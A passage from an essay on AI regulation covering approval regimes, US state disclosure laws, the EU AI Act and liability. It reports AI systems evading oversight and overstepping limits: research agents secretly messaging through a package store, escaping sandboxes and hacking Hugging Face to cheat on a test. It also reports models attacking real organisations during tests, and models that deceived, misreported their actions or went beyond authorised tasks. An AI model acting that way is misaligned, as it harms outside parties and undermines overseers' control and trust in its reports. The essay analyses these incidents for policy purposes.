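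The FDA didn't start with these powers. The federal law of 1906 let the government inspect most medicines and remove them only after they had gone on sale. The government began reviewing medicines before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, after several crises and much progress in pharmacology and statistics. Carpenter and Ezell think lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could prepare for stricter rules in the same way. In his earlier draft, Carpenter suggested that governments could try parts of an approval system without building a whole FDA, and that rules for AI might be easier to reverse than rules elsewhere.

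Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning slowly may mean learning from a catastrophe. Stein drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, arguing that governments should start building now because the FDA took a hundred years to develop and there won't be that much time with AI. Dunlop argued that the FDA acquired its expertise through the approval gate, because companies had to hand over what they knew. The two sides disagree about whether the science of testing has to come before the gate or would develop as a result of it. The history of medicines partly supports both. The FDA spent about thirty years without a general power to review drugs before sale, but its later demand for evidence did a lot to standardise clinical trials.

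### What is the product?

The molecule in a pill is the same in the factory, the trial and the patient, so if three thousand people take it, reviewers can combine the results. Frontier models change more easily, and an authority would have to decide which changes produce a new product. It could approve the weights, the whole system that customers use (including its instructions, tools and filters), or the company's process for making and changing models, but each option has problems.

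If a developer changes its model every week, reviewing every version would be unworkable, but a review of only the first would soon be of little use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March the system may be able to do much more, although the company could truthfully describe each adjustment as minor. An AI authority could require a new review once a model differs enough from the last version the authority examined, rather than from last week's version, much as the FAA separates amended certificates from new ones. It could also agree with the company in advance on a plan for future changes, an FDA practice that Hendrix mentions among the ideas in Stein and Dunlop's report. The authority would then be approving the company's procedures as much as the model.

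A model can also become a different product without any change to its weights, for example when someone connects it to a web browser, a laboratory robot or a hundred copies of itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes experiments the company ran after its models broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computers outside its assigned task, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. These are the company's own experiments, some of them preliminary. If the results hold up, an authority that examined only the customer version would learn little about what the model does without that protection, while one that examined the model alone might refuse a product that is fairly safe as sold.

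Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that assessors should allow for substantial improvements after deployment when they decide whether a model is safe. This treats the product as the model plus whatever people are likely to attach to it. It is probably the right approach for catastrophic risks, but assessors must predict tools that don't exist yet, and if they are cautious, they will count dangers that never appear.

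Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, raises the question of who should be responsible for the result. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an approved model on its own records and the copy stops refusing dangerous requests. The hospital made the change, but it probably lacks the expertise to test the model and hasn't seen the developer's confidential information about it. Carpenter and Ezell expect this to be a common problem for companies that adapt other people's models. If the copy still runs on the developer's computers, the authority could approve the original model on the condition that the developer tests copies and monitors how people use them. Someone could then still withdraw the hospital's product, and the authority could find out whether a fault in one copy is likely to appear in the others.

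Controls on cars, aircraft and medicines all rely on correcting mistakes later, through recalls, directives or withdrawal. None of these works once a developer has released a model's weights and thousands of people have downloaded them. The only effective decision is therefore the one made before release, and the product is in effect every version that anyone will ever make from those weights. Nuclear accounting doesn't help either, because it can reveal lost plutonium only by showing that the plant has less of it, and a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place.

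So the authority would need different definitions of what it is approving. If a model stays on the developer's computers, the authority could approve a system and set conditions on changes. For open weights, it would have to judge the weights themselves and assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. This is more complicated than drug approval, but legislators could write the definitions into a statute.

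### Whether release is the right moment

Such a rule also assumes that the danger starts, or at least becomes serious, when a product leaves the company. Two disclosures in July 2026 showed that this is wrong for frontier models.

The first concerned OpenAI, whose *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in May and June the company was training several research models it didn't intend to release. It ran them as agents, which used software tools and worked through long tasks by themselves. Many were supposed to work separately and offline, but some found ways to leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and then to reach the internet through it.

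An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the store as a message board, and the staff on duty advised that nobody needed to stop it. The store broke down under the load on 4 July. OpenAI removed the agents' access, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests, but by 8 July agents had found another way out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

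The agents were trying to cheat on a test that asked them to exploit flaws in software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents looked for answers elsewhere, and some guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They obtained passwords and some private data there. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents four days later.

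Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what happened in May and June is therefore largely OpenAI's own.

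OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). The company found that its models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test computers were online.

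The three models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after writing in its reasoning that the target was real, while the research model stopped. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic still hadn't managed to reach the third by the end of July.

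Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, and the facts mostly support that. Its agents used a connection that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's got around barriers. But the open connection alone doesn't easily explain Opus 4.7's behaviour.

An approval rule that applied only at release would probably have missed both sets of incidents. The authority would never have reviewed the OpenAI model that did most of the damage, because nobody planned to release it. Some of OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, but it had fewer safeguards in the test. The authority could reasonably have approved the commercial version. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

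A bigger problem for supporters of approval is that the harm happened during safety testing. Testers remove safeguards to learn what a model can do at its most dangerous. A rule that required more of these tests before release would create more chances for accidents unless it also governed how companies run them. The FDA handles the same problem by reviewing plans for human trials before they start. Supporters of an "FDA for AI" usually mean final approval, but the July incidents are a better argument for this earlier review.

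### Internal use and the reply that oversight can start earlier

Before release, companies not only test their best models but also use them internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that develop them. Kwon and Casper explain why this can be riskier than public use. Employees may use versions that refuse nothing, and may let a model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other models. If something goes wrong, there are no customers or journalists to notice. A model can also gradually go from an experiment to an everyday tool, with no clear point that a law could define as deployment.

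Existing rules partly cover AI models that companies use internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, define deployment as giving a model to a third party, but they require large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Companies must consider those risks before using a model "extensively" within the company, but neither law defines "extensively." According to Kwon and Casper, the states receive summaries rather than test data and have no independent way to check them. In the European Union, the AI Act can apply to an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use, but detailed reports on a model are due only when the company places it on the market.

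The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal has a wider gap. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Officials would also have to know that a secret model existed before they could ask for it.

Supporters of approval can reply that a government need not wait for release. It could require a licence to train, which would involve the authority before the model exists. Kwon and Casper describe other options, such as starting oversight when a company comes to rely on a model's work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. These triggers follow the danger closely but depend on what the company reports. A limit on the total computing power a model uses inside the company would be easier to check, though it might cover harmless work and miss dangerous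 work. Once oversight begins, the company could keep records for inspectors so that oversight continues as the model changes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter version, in which developers report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

An authority that controls release can also use that power to enforce rules on how companies use their models internally. One penalty Kwon and Casper consider is barring a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use follows the rules. This could work even for a research model the company never means to sell, because it has other models it does want to sell. The penalty gives the authority some leverage over conduct that a release check can't detect, but only if someone finds out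 about it, so Kwon and Casper emphasize protecting employees who report violations.

The reply succeeds, but it changes the analogy. Amodei reserves the comparison with nuclear materials for later systems that might threaten humanity as a whole. But the comparison already fits the narrower question of when control should begin, since a model can do harm while it is still in its maker's possession. An authority that starts this early can't rely on a finished product and its test results, so it has to judge the company's staff, security and procedures, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. It also has to decide how much ordinary research to cover, without burdening harmless experiments or letting companies escape control by calling almost anything research.

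## What disclosure laws require and the case for relying on them

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier models. California's came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, about a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which would also have required safety protocols and incident reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have gone further and forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but neither prohibition took effect.

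New York also cut its maximum penalties to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. The original bill had set them at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

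### What the three states require

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take much of their wording from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), so most of the duties can be described together.

All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only large developers face the main fines, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and published nothing about it would break the law but not face those fines.

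A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages internal use. The states don't set the thresholds or choose the safeguards, so a company can set itself an undemanding standard, but the state can fine it for failing to meet that standard. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

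The California and New York frameworks are nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but New York requires the company to describe its methods "in detail", which may help state lawyers enforce the law.

The second public document is a transparency report, due no later than the day a company deploys a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to give only basic information, such as a contact address, the release date, the languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though they don't have to use any. They may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, and keep the full text for five years. They also must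 not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
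- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The reporting requirement is narrower than it sounds. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first heading until somebody got hurt. It is also unclear whether California required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody died, so only the fourth heading could apply, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and what their behaviour showed about the risk of catastrophe.

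The main differences between the states are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one has happened |
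| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest main fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| First public summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

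If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A developer there can't gain time by putting off its conclusion, as the five-day rule for cars allows.

California and Illinois forbid developers to punish or silence employees who report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In a California lawsuit, once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage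 or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees, and all employees in New York, would have to rely on general whistleblower laws.

New York and Illinois have one rule that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of running the law. The fine for ignoring the rule is $1,000 a day. In Carpenter's terms, the rule is a gate without evidence, because the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts but no information about the model.

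### The Illinois audits

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It is entitled to see the unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies.

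The audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, where it has departed from them, and whether its internal controls work. It would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised, but, like the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, it would probably pass a company whose promised test was useless. The company publishes a redacted version of the report within 30 days. The state receives the same redacted version, even though it enforces the law.

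Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from transparency to verification. That seems right if "verification" means that the auditor checks the company's account of itself and doesn't certify the model.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, must also publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents that the office can demand.

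The Act is vague about how to do this, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code has a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company sends the AI Office its safety framework and, normally before release, a report on each model describing its risks and safeguards and explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days, for some other serious harms.

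The American transparency reports are public, whereas the full European ones go to officials, and a company need publish summaries only where this helps others to assess or reduce the risks. European fines are also much larger. They can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The most that California could demand for one violation is $1 million. (The Commission can also restrict a model, which takes the AI Act beyond disclosure.)

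### How a report is supposed to make anyone safer

A published report can reduce risk only if someone able to judge it reads it and can take action against the developer, such as a lawsuit or an investigation. Developers who expect this will fix problems before they publish. Most of the benefit would probably come from these early fixes, which are hard to measure because the problems never appear in a report.

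In a simpler case of disclosure, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent afterwards. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data in 2019 and found that an earlier salmonella outbreak explained the apparent improvement. So the evidence for disclosure is disputed even when the report is a single letter and customers can easily eat elsewhere.

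A frontier developer's report is usually a system card, a long document about a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, revealed that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had tested an early version and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic wrote that it had largely fixed the problem before release. The first purpose of disclosure is to inform outsiders, and few would have known about this advice without the card. SB 53 might not have led Anthropic to disclose it, though, because the law now requires developers to report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which may not include what they advised.

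A competitor may be the best reader of an incident report, because it understands the problem and has similar tests to check. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own test runs, and within days Anthropic found its three break-ins. The episode shows that incident reports are worth having, since one company's disclosure can uncover another's failures.

The reports that companies file under the state laws would not have worked this way, because they are confidential. They go to a state agency, which in California is the Office of Emergency Services, the office that handles earthquakes and wildfires. The agency can pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but competitors and researchers will see only a yearly summary without names. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a break-in can help the next attacker,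 but it means the outcome depends on whether a few officials understand the reports.

A developer that published its safety report late used to risk mostly embarrassment. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public and published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments, but they could do little else. Under SB 53 a late report is a violation. However, Google had called the early version experimental, and the state laws don't count sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment. A company might argue that a public preview qualifies for that exception.

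An early dispute about SB 53 shows how the law could work. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The group could make the accusation because it could compare the framework with the model's system card. But it couldn't take OpenAI to court under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. The case would also have depended on how to interpret a sentence that OpenAI had written.

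There is some evidence of compliance on paper. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and kept it separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. This presumably lets the company make voluntary promises that it would not be willing to be fined for breaking. California's first figures on incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027. They will be totals, so they may not reveal much about any one company.

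### The case for starting with disclosure

A legislature has to know what safe conduct is before it can prescribe it. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew this very well for frontier models, and regulators knew less than developers. Amodei connects this problem to Friedrich Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until they have become hard to manage. A legislature needs to know less to write a disclosure law, because it can require a developer to explain how it tests for biological risk without first deciding what the right test is.

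The case for relying on disclosure laws is especially strong for states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's view that states should require published assessments, incident reports and audits, and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified information. OpenAI would obviously prefer a few similar laws to fifty different ones, but it is hard to see how a state emergency agency could test whether a model helps someone build a weapon. Lehane also wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, so he isn't arguing for disclosure alone.

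Early rules also waste effort when the people writing them don't yet know which risks matter. Amodei says Anthropic learned this from its own voluntary policies. When it wrote a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that turned out to matter very little could take 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. The figure looks like an impression rather than a measurement, and it comes from a company that would have to pay for compliance. But Anthropic's staff knew the technology and wanted the rules to work. A legislature would probably have done worse, and it would have found its mistakes harder to correct.

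A law from 2023, when most people used these models as chatbots, might well have required developers to test how a model answers dangerous questions. Developers would still be running those tests in 2026, but the tests would not have covered agents that leave each other messages in a store of software packages.

Disclosure laws avoid this by letting each company revise its own framework, but a company can then drop an important requirement. Supporters can reply that the company must publish the change and its reasons, so people will at least know about it. Whether that is enough again depends on the people who read what the company publishes.

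Disclosure laws also produce evidence that legislators can use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says California is starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation, without freezing a useful technology. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that their reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient. If every large developer has to report on the same subjects, outsiders can compare them and see which practices are common, which are rare and which fail. Legislators can then turn the practices that work into binding standards. SB 53 follows this method to some extent. It adopts key elements of a report by a state expert group, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and a state department must recommend each year whether to update its definitions.

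A mistaken disclosure rule also does limited damage. If a required report is useless, some employees have wasted their time, and the legislature can repeal the requirement. If an authority wrongly refuses to approve a model, nobody gets to use it, and people may never find out what they missed. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure when the risks are uncertain. It becomes weaker as the danger grows, because a wrong decision to release a model could then be irreversible.

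Disclosure is a first step. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely, and called it "foundational but limited". Anthropic supported all three state laws, but as preparation for stricter ones.

The plan depends on evidence arriving before the decisions it should inform, which hasn't happened so far. Illinois legislators added audits in May 2026, seven months before California's first incident summary was due, so they can't have learned from it. New York's first summary is due a year after California's, and Illinois's a year after that.

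## The argument that disclosure is not enough

Anthropic supported disclosure laws as a way to gather evidence for a more precise law later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that these laws were no longer enough because "now the risks are clearly here". He also worries about speed, because Congress can take several years to act and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. He thinks even the current proposals are at least a year behind the technology.

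The existence of dangerous models doesn't by itself make disclosure inadequate. A government could still rely on reports and lawsuits if developers kept dangerous models back of their own accord, if readers of the reports could stop a release, or if courts could put right whatever went wrong. The argument therefore needs several premises, and Amodei states only the first of these outright:

- The risks are definite enough for a law to target.
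- Developers won't reliably hold back a dangerous model by themselves.
- People who read a safety report can't stop a release, and many of the people at risk aren't customers.
- Nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

If all of these claims are true, somebody outside the company needs the power to stop a release. This conclusion is weaker than a case for requiring approval, because a government could have that power and still let companies release most models without asking permission.

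### Are the risks definite enough?

Amodei's main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious software flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a computer just by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The last model Anthropic had released to the public found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

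The figure of "thousands" is Anthropic's own. The company described only a few flaws in detail, because publishing the rest before anyone had fixed them would have helped attackers. For many of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the details, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic had found them in April.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. It had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

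This was an easy target in some ways. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version later finished the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so a second developer soon had a model with similar abilities.

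These results are good evidence that a model can take over a weakly protected network once someone has given it access. They are weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, partly because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Still, cyberattack comes close to meeting Amodei's condition, because people can identify the danger, test for it and measure how quickly it is growing.

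The evidence on biological weapons is much less clear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explained that the company's models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. Anthropic could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either.

Anthropic also supported a randomised trial of whether AI helps people in a real laboratory, in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks related to making a virus. Of those who could use AI, 5.2 per cent completed the series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who could not. That is about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It also used models from the middle of 2025. As Anthropic says, such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the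 time they finish. The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of 2025 didn't give novices the skills of a virologist, but poor evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from 2026.

The effect of this uncertainty depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's account suggests that if developers had to prove a model safe, the company might not be able to do so for biology. The government would probably also fail if it had to prove the same model dangerous, and the model would then be released.

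In his essay, Amodei said only that serious risks from models acting on their own "may not be far behind". A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody died, but the break-in made it harder to call loss of control speculative.

Automated AI research is the hardest of his four risks to define. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy set the threshold for it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The company reworded this in April because it could be read in two ways. It revised the threshold again in July, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A legislature with less expertise would presumably find this even harder.

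So Amodei is right about cyberattacks and probably right about loss of control. For biology and automated research, he is asking governments to act on plausible risks that nobody can yet measure well. That may well be sensible when the possible harm is so large, but it isn't clear that these risks are already here.

### Do developers hold back by themselves?

Anthropic's conduct is some of the best evidence that they often won't. In September 2023 it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

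Anthropic dropped that language in February 2026. It now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, in only two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It says it can also pause in other situations and would strongly consider doing so.

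Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Each company might be willing to wait if the others did, but none wants to wait alone. This is a standard argument for a binding rule, which would assure each company that its competitors had to wait too.

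The change was smaller than it looked, however. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund pointed out that a footnote in the older policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same capability. The company also kept all the safeguards it already had. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. They also accepted that the old policy had given the company a bad incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive requirements.

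They also argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic ought to be campaigning much harder for regulation. Amodei's essay did roughly that about three months later.

There is also evidence that developers hold models back. Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public in April, although no law prevented it from doing so. It gave the model to a group of companies that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Axios reported that OpenAI was planning a similarly limited release for a comparable model.

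But the restriction was temporary. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the Mythos class, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards. So the company alone decided how much time defenders would get and when the safeguards were good enough.

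OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger counterexample. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but in late September it said it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Anthropic launched a new model on the same day, so OpenAI held back its product while a competitor was releasing one.

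OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, training on its most advanced models was already paused after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. The company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

Customers would also have noticed the faults. Few people want to pay for an assistant that does things they didn't ask for and then misreports them. They would be much less likely to notice that a model gave slightly too much help to a bioterrorist. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that a developer will hold back a model when releasing it would hurt both safety and sales, but weaker evidence about what a developer will do when the two conflict.

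All this shows that developers sometimes hold models back, but the argument assumes only that they won't all do so every time. Suppose that five companies can each build a dangerous model, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of holding it back. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. In practice the decisions aren't independent, and competition probably makes things worse, because once one company releases its model, the others have less reason to wait.

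### What readers of a report can do

The state laws let a developer publish its report on the day of release, so a reader who finds something alarming can only complain about a model that is already out.

The people who could put pressure on the developer are often not the people in danger, since the victims of an attack may never have been its customers. Economists call this an externality, because the developer and its customers agree on a price while other people bear part of the harm.

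Investors also read reports, but their interests differ from those of other readers. In October 2026, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published an opinion article that discussed Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Reuters had seen the draft prospectus, which warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning may protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, but it does nothing for everyone else, who never chose to take the risk.

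Shareholders might even push a company to sell a model when they know exactly how dangerous it is. The same article cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. About 80 per cent of that is non-cancellable, so the company would owe more than $400 billion even if it paused.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI better supports giving some public body a clear power to stop releases than relying on published reports. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued in June 2026 and later asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A defender of disclosure could cite the case to show that some readers have real power, because if Uthmeier won, a state official would have stopped releases without any new approval law. But he would have relied on the court's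 power to give orders, with OpenAI's disclosures serving at most as evidence. The judge would also have to decide under laws that were not written for this purpose.

Published reports can prevent harm when the reader can fix something, as when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. But they can't force a developer to delay a release.

### Can developers pay for the harm afterwards?

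Someone who distrusts approval could accept everything so far and propose liability instead. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to be careful, and no official has to decide in advance what "careful" means. Liability also works well with disclosure, because if a company publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, a victim's lawyer can use the framework as evidence in court.

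In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell described four considerations that help decide whether liability or safety regulation works better. Two of them favour liability for frontier models. Developers know more about the risks than officials do, and a liability system costs little to run if nothing goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to examine safe models as well as dangerous ones.

Shavell's other two considerations favour regulation. One is whether the company that caused the harm might escape a lawsuit. Suppose an attacker uses several models, some of them stolen or free to download, to help design a pathogen. The victims might never manage to find out which models he used and then persuade a court that one of them made a difference and that its developer should have prevented the misuse.

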